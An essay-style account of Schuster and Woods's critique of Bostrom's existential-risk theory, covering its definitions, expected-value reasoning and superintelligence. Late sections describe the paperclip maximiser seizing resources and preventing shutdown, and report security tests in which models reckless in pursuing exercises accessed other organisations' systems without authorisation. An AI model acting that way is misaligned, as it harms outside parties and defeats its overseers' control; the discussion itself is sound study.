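# Joshua Schuster's critique of existential risk in Calamity Theory

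## Joshua Schuster, the book, and the theory it criticises

An existential risk is the danger of a disaster that would kill everyone or leave survivors permanently unable to become what they might have been. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2002, and a research field with its own institutes and wealthy donors has since grown up around it. Joshua Schuster, a literary scholar at Western University in London, Ontario, is one of the field's critics from the humanities. He and Derek Woods wrote *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk* (2021). They object, among other things, that Bostrom's theory takes little account of the fact that some communities face far more danger than others.

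### From zoo tigers to Bostrom

Schuster studied English at the University of Pennsylvania, where he received his doctorate in 2007, and philosophy at Nanterre, outside Paris. He joined Western University in 2008, was an associate professor when *Calamity Theory* came out, and has been a full professor since 2023. His first book, *The Ecology of Modernism* (2015), examined American modernist writing and music from 1900 to 1950 alongside the environmental problems of those decades. The book won a prize from Canada's association for literature and the environment.

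By then he had been giving talks on extinction for four years. His interest began at the zoo, as he told Copuroglu for *How to Think About Extinction*, a profile on Western's website. About 3,000 tigers live in the wild and more than 10,000 in captivity, but most of the captive tigers are inbred or crossbred and cannot be released. So whether the tiger is close to extinction depends partly on what counts as a tiger. Halfway through the project he decided he could not write about vanishing animals without writing about human violence, because colonisers had also used the language of extinction against Indigenous peoples.

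In *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of The Good Robot podcast, Schuster recalled that he was trying to read everything on extinction when he came across Bostrom, a philosopher with "a pretty remarkably developed understanding" of it, from an angle he had never considered. Schuster had been treating extinction as something with a history, whose meaning shifts with the people who use the word, while Bostrom treated it as a possible future event with a probability and an amount of harm. Schuster planned a chapter on the difference for *What Is Extinction?*, his 2023 study of last animals, but it grew too long for the book.

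Woods, his co-author, started in forestry and ecology, moved to English literature and philosophy, and now teaches communication and media at McMaster University. Woods says Schuster is the project's first author and took the lead because of his work on extinction.

The University of Minnesota Press published *Calamity Theory*, a 136-page book, in October 2021 as part of its Forerunners: Ideas First series. The publisher's description of the book places the series "between fresh ideas and finished books", so readers can expect an argument that is still being developed. The book has an introduction, "What Is Existential Risk?", and three chapters, "Endgame Philosophy", "Probability and Speculation" and "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk". The conclusion is titled "Opening the 'Letter from Utopia'".

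### The definition of 2002

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) described risks along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group in danger, intensity is how badly each member would fare, and probability is the best current subjective estimate that the bad outcome will happen. Bostrom set probability aside and classified risks by three levels of scope and two of intensity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
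|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them beyond recovery, as life imprisonment does to a person or permanent enslavement does to a people. An existential risk is the risk of a terminal outcome on a global scale, which would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

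Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable", along with a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events could be terminal for the groups they target. His scheme treats genocide as terminal but local, which follows directly from its definition of scope. Schuster and Woods think this shows something wrong with the scheme.

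Probability here means what people can reasonably believe, so a risk can be real at the time even if it later turns out that there was no danger. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, since people have to base decisions on what they know at the time.

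### Four ways to lose the future

Much of the theory depends on the clause about "potential", which comes from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to move beyond the present limits of body, mind and lifespan. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, as Ough recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom and his institute. Bostrom uses "posthuman" for the condition that such technology might bring about. Only the first of his four classes of existential risk is simply extinction.

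He calls a sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate, a *bang*. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is at the top of his list, in which someone releases bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. Further down is a badly programmed superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculating machine to solve it.

In a *crunch*, human life continues but never becomes posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after burning the most accessible coal and oil, leaving the survivors without the means to rebuild. A *shriek* is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagines an upload, a mind copied from a brain into a computer, that improves itself so quickly that it takes control of the world and stops anyone else from doing the same. In a *whimper*, a posthuman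 civilisation arises but gradually loses whatever made it worth having. That could happen in a race to colonise space, if the winners were the replicators that put all their resources into launching more probes.

The names "bangs" and "whimpers" recall T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". Schuster told The Good Robot that he found the vocabulary heavy with jargon, though he credited Bostrom with imagination about the future. The classes also commit Bostrom to the strong claim that a crunch would be an existential disaster even if it left billions of people alive, and perhaps content, for as long as the Earth stays habitable, because they would never get any further. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs. His subjective opinion was that it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

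### What changed in 2013

Bostrom (2013) revised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, written for a policy journal. The grid now has five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity, the new name for intensity, runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is pan-generational and crushing. Future generations now have their own levels, whereas humanity's successors appeared only in passing in the original grid, under "global".

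Bostrom also reworded his definition of existential risk, adding two important words, "premature" and "desirable". An existential risk now threatens the "premature extinction" of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic ...".

"Premature" means before technological maturity, the state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. If humanity reached that state, made good use of it and died out only when the universe ran out of usable energy, Bostrom would call the outcome an existential success.

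The word "desirable" brings a value judgement into the main definition, where in 2002 it had appeared only in the account of shrieks. One of Bostrom's own cases explains why he wanted it. In that case, machines replace people and build a rich and capable civilisation, but nothing in it is conscious. The revised definition counts this future as a catastrophe because, for all its capability, it contains nothing anyone has reason to want. Bostrom accepts that nobody can classify such cases without first saying what is desirable. He writes that extinction and stagnation are matters of description, while his other two classes depend on norms.

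He also renamed those classes. Bangs became human extinction and crunches became permanent stagnation. Shrieks correspond roughly to flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". He split up the whimpers, moving the colonisation race into flawed realisation and conquest by hostile aliens into a new class, subsequent ruination, which covers good beginnings that later go wrong.

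In all four, the "humanity" at risk is broader than the human species. Bostrom uses the word to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and by "intelligent" he means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. It need not be a loss if people altered themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, but making such a change permanently impossible might be.

### The arithmetic

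Bostrom's main argument for putting this kind of risk before others is a calculation, and he states its assumptions openly. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet.

He borrows a thought experiment from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between the first and the second, but Parfit saw it between the second and the third, because the surviving one per cent could have had descendants for a billion years.

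Bostrom puts numbers on that gap. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. The next step uses expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose some project lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸, and

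10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

On these assumptions, a reduction far too small for anyone to notice is worth as much as saving a hundred million people for certain.

This is his cautious version, which assumes no space travel and no digital minds. If future minds ran on computers, he puts the lower bound at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then gives that figure only a one per cent chance of being right and supposes a cut in risk of only a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He writes that this cut would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs give 10³⁰ (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰), so he understates his case, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

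With totals this large, the precise estimate hardly matters. If the cautious figure were a thousand times smaller, the same project would still be worth 100,000 lives. It matters much more whether people who never come to exist have lost anything, and whether anyone could know that a project had changed the odds by one part in a hundred million. Bostrom concedes that much of the risk may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method assigns a precise probability, and he admits in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems. But he argues that this ignorance is no comfort. If an analysis finds a disaster almost impossible, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake may be larger than the chance of disaster it reports, and most of the risk then comes from the possibility of that mistake.

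He draws a rule of thumb from the calculation, called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a guide for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and says it is not an absolute principle because there are other moral ends.

Bostrom also gives reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that do not depend on population figures such as 10¹⁶, so rejecting the arithmetic does not answer his whole theory. He cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a vast shared project that deserves loyalty. Bostrom suggests that each generation may have a custodian's duty to hand on what it inherited. He also argues from uncertainty about values. If people do not yet know what would make the future good, they have reason to keep their options open and improve their judgement,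 and an existential catastrophe would end the chance to do either. None of these arguments shows that existential risk should outrank every other cause.

### Institutes and donors

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million. According to Ough, the institute's small share was enough to fund a few people for three years. One of Bostrom's first hires was Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who also helped to found effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Effective altruists first focused on global poverty. Many later moved towards longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and changed their donations accordingly. Ord's book on existential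 risk, *The Precipice*, appeared in 2020. Hazel (2020) reports in *In Optimism Lies Urgency* that Ord estimates the chance of catastrophe in the coming century at one in six.

People who had made fortunes in technology paid for much of the growth. Elon Musk praised Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* and soon became a donor. The institute's largest backer was Open Philanthropy, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give money. Cambridge gained a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and on The Good Robot Woods named Musk and Jaan Tallinn, of Skype, among those who had put millions into the field. Woods was drawn to the subject partly because of this money, as he thought that studying existential risk could teach him something about the ideology of Silicon Valley.

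Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. By the time it closed, AI companies, government agencies and other research centres had taken up its questions.

Much of the work now done under the name of existential risk is policy analysis of future threats, and Woods said in the same interview that it makes little use of the original model. He and Schuster wrote mostly about that model, as Bostrom and Ord set it out. In his view, it still dominates the lectures and magazine articles that introduce the public to the idea.

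## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and what future people are owed

### Intelligent life

Bostrom set out to protect "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Schuster and Woods object to the phrase. On The Good Robot, Schuster pointed out that it doesn't mention humans, animals or anything ecological. In the book's third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods (2021) add that Bostrom never really defines the intelligence he values, though he gives some weight to IQ tests. They think there are several kinds of intelligence, including ecological, emotional and ethical, and see no need to accept his idea of it.

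*Calamity Theory* takes an argument from the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook's essay "Lives Worth Living". Colebrook says that scenarios like Bostrom's define humanity by intelligence rather than by membership of a species, so intelligence is what has to survive. Its disappearance would be extinction, whereas the destruction of a people while intelligence survived elsewhere would be "merely" genocide. Colebrook thinks this reasoning inevitably divides lives into better and worse ones. She also objects that it ignores the long history of violence by people who were considered more intelligent than their victims.

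Bostrom has a reasonable answer to part of this. The capacity for science and cumulative culture he means belongs to humanity as a whole, and his definition doesn't give more intelligent people more weight. He also writes that intelligence may be necessary for a desirable future but is not sufficient. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves goes further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of possible definitions, by adding sentience to the description of the life whose early end would be a catastrophe. In her account, intelligence matters mostly for what it makes possible. She writes in a footnote that a takeover by machines that felt nothing need not be a catastrophe if they went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives.

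The ranking still appears in other forms, though. Greaves thinks the loss of humanity would be worse than the loss of any other species, partly because humans have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals. Bostrom expects advanced technology to allow extremely long and fulfilling lives, and a calculation that adds up well-being would give each of those lives more weight than a present one. Neither claim justifies ranking living people by IQ. But a theory that values lives by their capacity for well-being needs a separate principle of equality to rule out such comparisons, and neither definition includes one.

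Schuster and Woods don't fully agree with Colebrook. She is suspicious of any wish to persist, and even of care for a shared world, because people have so often denied that animals have a world to care about. Schuster and Woods reply that nobody can reason without some calculation, and that lasting institutions of justice have to weigh one person's rights against another's. They would keep calculation as a tool for assessing risks.

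### Remaining human

According to Schuster and Woods, Bostrom makes it "an existential failure to remain merely human". Schuster said on the podcast The Good Robot that he found this definition astonishing because it allows only one story with a good ending.

This accurately describes the 2002 paper and its crunches. The 2013 version requires less, because technological maturity depends on what a civilisation could do. A mature civilisation could alter human biology but would not have to, so people who reached maturity and stayed recognisably human would not have stagnated.

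A society that never got that far would fail under both versions. In 2013 Bostrom listed "plateauing" as a kind of permanent stagnation, in which progress levels off perhaps somewhat above today's technology but far below the maximum. Even if people lived on such a plateau for a billion years, in peace and with enough to eat, Bostrom would class it as an existential catastrophe "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because mature technology could have supported far more lives and better ones. He would do so even though many people would gladly choose that future, which might seem to make it "desirable" in the sense of the main definition.

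Cremer and Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, make the same complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They doubt that many people would put a sustainable and equal society lasting a billion years in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, and they describe that classification as a fringe position.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without naming any particular technology. He wants people to make the world safe first and then work out together what that potential is, over a long period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to a potential before knowing what it is. They also note that Ord's last chapter dwells on expansion into space, and that he counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe.

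Ord's practical reason for distrusting a standstill is that natural disasters would eventually kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess from his book that natural extinction risk is 0.05 per cent a century or less. At 0.05 per cent, humanity would last about 200,000 years on average, a small part of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable. Cremer and Kemp answer that people might protect themselves from asteroids and supervolcanoes with present technology, or with a few new tools, without developing everything else. If they are right, the danger of standing still is a reason for some further research, but not for pursuing technological maturity.

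Greaves thinks "potential" makes sense only as another name for expected value. If it meant the best future still possible, almost nothing could destroy it. A world dictatorship with a 99 per cent chance of lasting until humanity died out would leave the best future possible, since there would still be a small chance of overthrowing it. She therefore asks how much expected value an event takes away. An event is an existential catastrophe if

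expected loss from the event > α × expected loss from immediate, painless extinction,

where α is a large fraction, such as 50 or 90 per cent. Her preferred version works out both losses from the evidence of whoever is judging, and counts only what the event would cause. Finding out that a dictatorship was permanent would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have been the takeover.

On this definition, humanity could fail to settle space without suffering a catastrophe, because something that never happens is not naturally called an event. The same seems true of never becoming posthuman. An event that permanently closed off either future might still qualify, and Bostrom's population figures matter in that case. Even if his future of 10⁵² digital lives had only one chance in 10³⁰ of coming about, it would add 10²² lives to the expected total, a million times the 10¹⁶ he allows for on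 Earth.

Greaves's wording therefore doesn't imply that people are wrong to stay as they are. But anyone who combines it with Bostrom's figures and simply adds up lives must call a permanent ban on digital minds a catastrophe, however well people live under it. Schuster and Woods's objection applies more to this way of adding up value than to any one definition. Greaves says that the enormous badness of early extinction follows naturally from adding up everyone's welfare, but that it is less clear on other views, such as those that judge an outcome by how it affects particular people.

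### Genocide and the cosmic future

Woods said on The Good Robot that in the original model, genocides and colonial famines are "blips" on the way to a higher intelligence, and that even people who weren't direct victims can find such language offensive. Bostrom's wording gives some support to this criticism. In 2002 he described the worst past wars and epidemics as tragic for those immediately affected, but as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole. In 2013 he published a graph of world population on which the Holocaust and both world wars are barely visible.

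A defender can reply that Bostrom uses the grid to sort harms by how far they reach, not to excuse any of them. He puts genocide at the highest level of intensity, citing the annihilation of several Native American peoples. He also printed the graph only to show that nobody can grasp the loss of the whole future by imagining something slightly worse than the Holocaust. This is a good answer to the charge that he thinks genocide unimportant, but it doesn't defend the passage about ripples, where he goes on to say that these disasters made no significant difference to the total of human suffering. A population graph can't establish that, because it shows how many people are alive, not how much they have suffered.

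The expected-value argument is a bigger problem than the grid. Bostrom values a tiny cut in existential risk at a hundred million lives, so by this argument a campaign certain to prevent a genocide of a million people would be worth only a hundredth as much. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom applied this reasoning to utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and are neutral about risk. He told them to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk*, a longtermist paper, quotes that line and argues against making existential risk the only priority.

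The argument does give preventing genocide a lower priority, at least for money and effort. Bostrom doesn't treat maxipok as absolute, and ranking good causes doesn't justify committing an atrocity. He also suggests that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives themselves. Preventing a genocide might then rank high because it made a world war less likely. Ord similarly treats large catastrophes as "risk factors" that can raise existential risk indirectly. This gives longtermists a reason to prevent genocide, but a strange one, because the people killed would count mostly for what their deaths might lead to.

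The classification also depends on knowing which disasters humanity would recover from, and Cremer and Kemp think nobody knows enough about human society to say. They regard it as one of history's great unanswered questions whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's long-term course. This uncertainty weakens the claim that past genocides left the long-term future much as it was. Indigenous writers for whom the end of a world has already happened raise a separate objection to that claim.

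### Jonas and the duty to leave a world

Schuster and Woods want a duty to future people that doesn't grow with how many there might be, and they find one in the work of Hans Jonas, a Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger and rethought existential philosophy after the Second World War. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that earlier moral philosophers assumed that the human condition was fixed and that actions had no far-reaching effects. Nuclear weapons, environmental destruction and genetic engineering made both assumptions false. In his view, people now had a duty to preserve the conditions that allow anyone to act well or badly, because they had become able to destroy them.

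Jonas starts from biology, arguing that humans evolved the capacity to take responsibility for more than their own physical needs, and so are now responsible for preserving that capacity. Schuster and Woods summarize this as the claim that humans "ought to maintain the ability to have oughts". Jonas turned it into a rule that people must not "compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

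A generation can fulfil this duty by leaving a habitable world with people in it who can still act responsibly. It doesn't have to abolish suffering, achieve immortality or make the future as full as possible. Bostrom's calculation has no such stopping point, because another good life always adds value. Both philosophers would condemn a war that killed everyone, Jonas because it would end responsibility and Bostrom mainly because it would prevent so many lives. The peaceful plateau would satisfy Jonas, but Bostrom would see it as an enormous loss. Bostrom also thinks a permanent change in human nature might be very desirable, whereas Schuster and Woods take Jonas's argument to rule out making such permanent decisions for later generations, and they extend the rule to animals.

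Jonas's rule has the advantage that nobody has to weigh a living person against 10¹⁶ possible ones. It is less useful when every choice carries some risk. A government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on preventing a pandemic with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, while expected value at least offers a way to begin. Cremer and Kemp cite a third position, from the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future births. Bostrom's own idea of each generation as a custodian is also close to Jonas's view.

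Schuster and Woods find one of Jonas's demands too large, that the world remain habitable "through all future time". They would almost prefer political thinkers to pick an arbitrary, medium-length span, such as the 100,000 years in *Into Eternity*, Michael Madsen's documentary about a nuclear waste storage site.

### The death of the sun

If standard cosmology is correct, no habitable world will last forever. The sun will swell into a red giant and then shrink to a white dwarf. People who had escaped to other stars would eventually face heat death, a state in which the universe has no usable energy left. In *Nihil Unbound*, the philosopher Ray Brassier argues that because extinction is certain, it has in a sense already happened, and it "already cancels" any meaning people find in their lives.

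Schuster and Woods contrast Brassier, who treats extinction as settled, with existential risk researchers such as Bostrom and Ord, who treat it as one possible outcome to avoid. They say the researchers either ignore the inevitable end or quietly end their time frame well before it. Even a posthuman civilisation would have to face the end of the universe. Schuster and Woods think that managing risk on a cosmic scale becomes an absurd way of denying extinction, and stops people from taking extinction into account in how they live together.

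This overlooks the word "premature" in the definition, which Greaves says is needed because humanity will die out at some point. Bostrom likewise gives the Earth only another billion years in his cautious estimate. A finite future can still matter greatly, just as a doctor has good reason to save a patient who will die of something else decades later. Heat death might limit the total number of lives, but it doesn't affect whether losing most of them would be bad.

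Brassier's conclusion would also undermine Schuster and Woods's own position. If a certain end made everything meaningless in advance, genocide would not be wrong and care would have no value, just as Bostrom's future would have none. They see this and reject his conclusion. They also question his physics, pointing out that he relies on only two scientific sources and that cosmologists such as Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok have proposed a cyclic universe with no final end. But doubts about heat death weaken their own charge that others are denying the inevitable. This leaves them with a distinction between the timescales on which people can plan to look after one another and the far longer ones on which they can only speculate.

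### The unlikely and the impossible

Schuster and Woods complain that existential risk researchers never properly distinguish unlikely disasters from impossible ones. They think this is a basic feature of the field, and it lets far-fetched scenarios stay on the list of risks because nobody has shown that they can't happen.

Bostrom blurs the distinction on purpose, because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. He gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. If the cave is empty, no lion could have eaten anyone there, but a person who can't tell should still treat it as unsafe.

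This is sound, but the cave is an easy case. People know that lions exist and live in caves, which gives them some basis for judging the chance. They have much less basis for judging the risk from a machine or weapon that nobody has built, and when the stakes are astronomical, even a tiny probability can determine the choice. Cremer and Kemp illustrate the danger with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The chance that he is telling the truth is minute but not zero, and multiplying it by so many days seems to justify handing over the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold under which researchers would give serious attention only to plausible risks, meaning those consistent with what people already know.

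Ord's estimates are too large for this problem to arise. He puts the total risk from all sources in the coming century at one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten. Woods confused the two on The Good Robot when he said some people give AI a one in six chance of driving humans extinct within the century. Ord's total covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction, though Cremer and Kemp note that the media repeatedly report it as the risk of extinction alone.

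Most of Ord's total risk estimate comes from AI, which he called the most speculative of the major risks in his book. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear how anyone could check such estimates, and worry that a precise figure sounds more scientific than it is. Published estimates also vary. In 2013 Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century were typical, while the astronomer Martin Rees has given even odds of collapse or extinction by 2100. These are informed judgements, and none is small enough to ignore, but they can't settle whether a particular scenario is unlikely or impossible.

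### Critics inside the field

Cremer and Kemp make much of the same case as Schuster and Woods. They call the approach of Bostrom and Ord "techno-utopian" and trace it to transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. They add evidence that few people hold such views. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

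Schuster and Woods want to change what "existential" means, while Cremer and Kemp want a better science of risk. They would separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. Researchers could then study threats to human survival without first agreeing about posthumans. Cremer and Kemp would also have citizens' assemblies decide which risks to take. Their approach would meet many of Schuster and Woods's objections to the definition while leaving most practical research on nuclear war or pandemics in place.

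Woods concedes that much of the field has moved on from the early model, which limits how far the book's conclusions apply. But the model was still current when the book came out. Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers by May 2021, compared with 24 for one of the few papers to propose another framework. Greaves's survey two years later shows that philosophers sympathetic to the field were still working on its basic definition and had answers to some of these objections.

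Schuster doesn't mention effective altruism by name in the chapter or on The Good Robot. He and Woods criticise utilitarianism and oppose extending it to "truly cosmic scales". That objection would count against effective altruists who choose causes by adding up the lives of the far future, but not against the movement's earlier work on global poverty.

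## Superintelligent AI as danger and as goal

Schuster and Woods agree with Bostrom more about artificial intelligence than about anything else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how anyone could safely build an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Schuster and Woods call his analyses "lengthy and astute" and accept the difficulties he describes. Programmers would have to write human ethics into a machine and make sure the machine followed them, and unexpected problems could still arise even if both steps worked. Researchers call this value alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually value.

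Schuster and Woods also share Bostrom's worry about control. A machine that could truly learn might rewrite its own code in its own favour, and its makers might then be unable to correct it. They accept that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they disagree with Bostrom about why anyone should want to build it, and they ask who gets to decide.

### Both the goal and the problem

On The Good Robot, Woods said that superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem". In Bostrom's theory, it is among the worst threats to humanity, and it is also close to what humanity is supposed to become. Schuster and Woods say Bostrom thinks it is too promising not to develop, since it might manage the climate, cure diseases and bring back extinct species. They quote I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who thought an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided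 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

One can consistently want a technology and fear it, and Woods himself says that the aim is a good version of superintelligence. But its builders would have to know beforehand which version they were building. Bostrom's theory also makes it hard to justify never trying to build superintelligence, because he counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Yet it allows developers to wait a very long time. In "Astronomical Waste", he calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it cut existential risk by one percentage point.

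People in the industry also see superintelligent AI as both a danger and a goal. *AI and the falling sky*, a *Journal of Medical Ethics* paper that criticises "calamity thinking" about AI, cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has worried that his own company's technology could endanger humanity.

Schuster and Woods don't call for a ban on superintelligent AI. They see no need for people to attach themselves to a superior intelligence, but they would welcome "some kinds of superintelligence" that gave people more room to care for one another. Schuster asked on the podcast The Good Robot why "superintelligence" couldn't mean caring for the planet in the first place.

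### Whose values?

People don't agree on values, so there is no single set to give a machine. Schuster and Woods think this disagreement is part of being human, because values vary with identity and experience, and nothing outside human life guarantees that one set is right.

Bostrom had considered this problem in *Superintelligence*, where he discusses a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a machine that would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and would act where those wishes agreed. The proposal assumes that people would agree more if they thought better, which Schuster and Woods give some reason to doubt. Still, people who disagree about how to live mostly agree that they don't want a machine to kill them. The objection therefore counts heavily against building a machine that would impose one idea of the good life on everybody, but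 much less against building one that stops when told to.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an announcement of a 2026 model, advertises it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". That description means little until someone says whose values set the standard.

Schuster and Woods also complain that Bostrom and his colleagues care more about alignment with machines than about alignment with animals. Schuster argued on The Good Robot that people have never consistently shared values with other animals, and that anyone who wants to understand conflicts between humans and AI should study this failure. The comparison is a good one, because many researchers worry less about a machine that hates people than about one that is indifferent to them, roughly as industrial societies are to most animals. Bostrom makes a similar comparison at the start of *Superintelligence*, where he says that the fate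 of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He uses it to warn people about their own future, whereas Schuster wants the gorillas' interests to count as well. A machine that faithfully served human wishes could make things worse for animals if it helped people do what they already do more efficiently.

### The paperclip factory

In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine told to maximise paperclip production turns everything on Earth, including people, into material for paperclips. Schuster and Woods call the idea of such a factory "a capitalist fever dream" and ask who would code a machine to make endless paperclips.

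The paperclip example doesn't require anyone to intend the disaster. The factory's owner wants a sensible number of paperclips, made without hurting anyone and sold to customers who need them. But the machine's goal includes only the number, so the machine has no reason to respect the rest. More resources would help it make more paperclips, and so would preventing anyone from switching it off. The disaster comes from the difference between what the owner wanted and what the owner specified. A 2015 article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the same reading of Bostrom, that the machine would be ruthless because people stood in the way of its objectives, not because it had chosen to revolt, as machines do in science fiction.

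Adding a limit may not help. Bostrom also imagines a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check.

The question about who would write such a program therefore misses the point as an objection, but the remark about capitalism is better. A company is unlikely to tell a machine to make endless paperclips, but it might well tell one to maximise profit, sales or the time people spend on a website. These are real commercial goals, and each leaves out most of what people care about. Read this way, Schuster and Woods's remark makes Bostrom's scenario more plausible.

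Recent evidence also supports the concern about badly specified goals. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real and were reckless in pursuing the exercises. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

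Nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to harm outsiders, just as nobody in Bostrom's factory wants people turned into paperclips. The resemblance is only partial, because the exercises were limited and one model stopped when it recognised that its surroundings were real. The incidents are evidence that a system can do harm by narrowly pursuing an ordinary task, but they do not show whether a much more capable machine would rewrite its own code or take over the world. Anthropic found that newer models took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of one incident, but still at rates that concerned it.

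### Dreyfus and the sense of a world

Schuster and Woods also suggest that a being that cares about its own finite life may be unable to share its values with a machine that has no such life. In support, they cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose books include *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Mehaffy (2024) says in a working paper on AI that this book and its update, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, did much to frame the debate over what AI can achieve.

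Dreyfus criticized programmers who tried to reduce intelligence to facts and rules. He argued that people see what matters in a situation without searching a list. Someone who walks into a kitchen to cook sees at once what is useful because they have a body, needs and a purpose there. A programmer could write a rule for picking out the relevant facts, but the machine would then need another rule for when to apply the first. In Schuster and Woods's summary, computers will never achieve general intelligence without a sense of being in the world and an intuition of the possibilities it offers.

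The claim is hard to reconcile with their other worries. If general intelligence is impossible for a computer, Bostrom's superintelligence is impossible too, and nobody could use it to dominate the world. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College, distinguished Dreyfus's criticism, which questioned the basis of AI's methods, from Bostrom's, which declares AI dangerous without examining those methods in detail. Dreyfus's argument does, however, help explain the paperclip machine. A human manager would know when to stop without being told, but the machine lacks that background sense.

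As a prediction about ability, his "never" looks much weaker than it did when *Calamity Theory* came out. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half had taken a professional at least 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best AI agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 per cent in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November.

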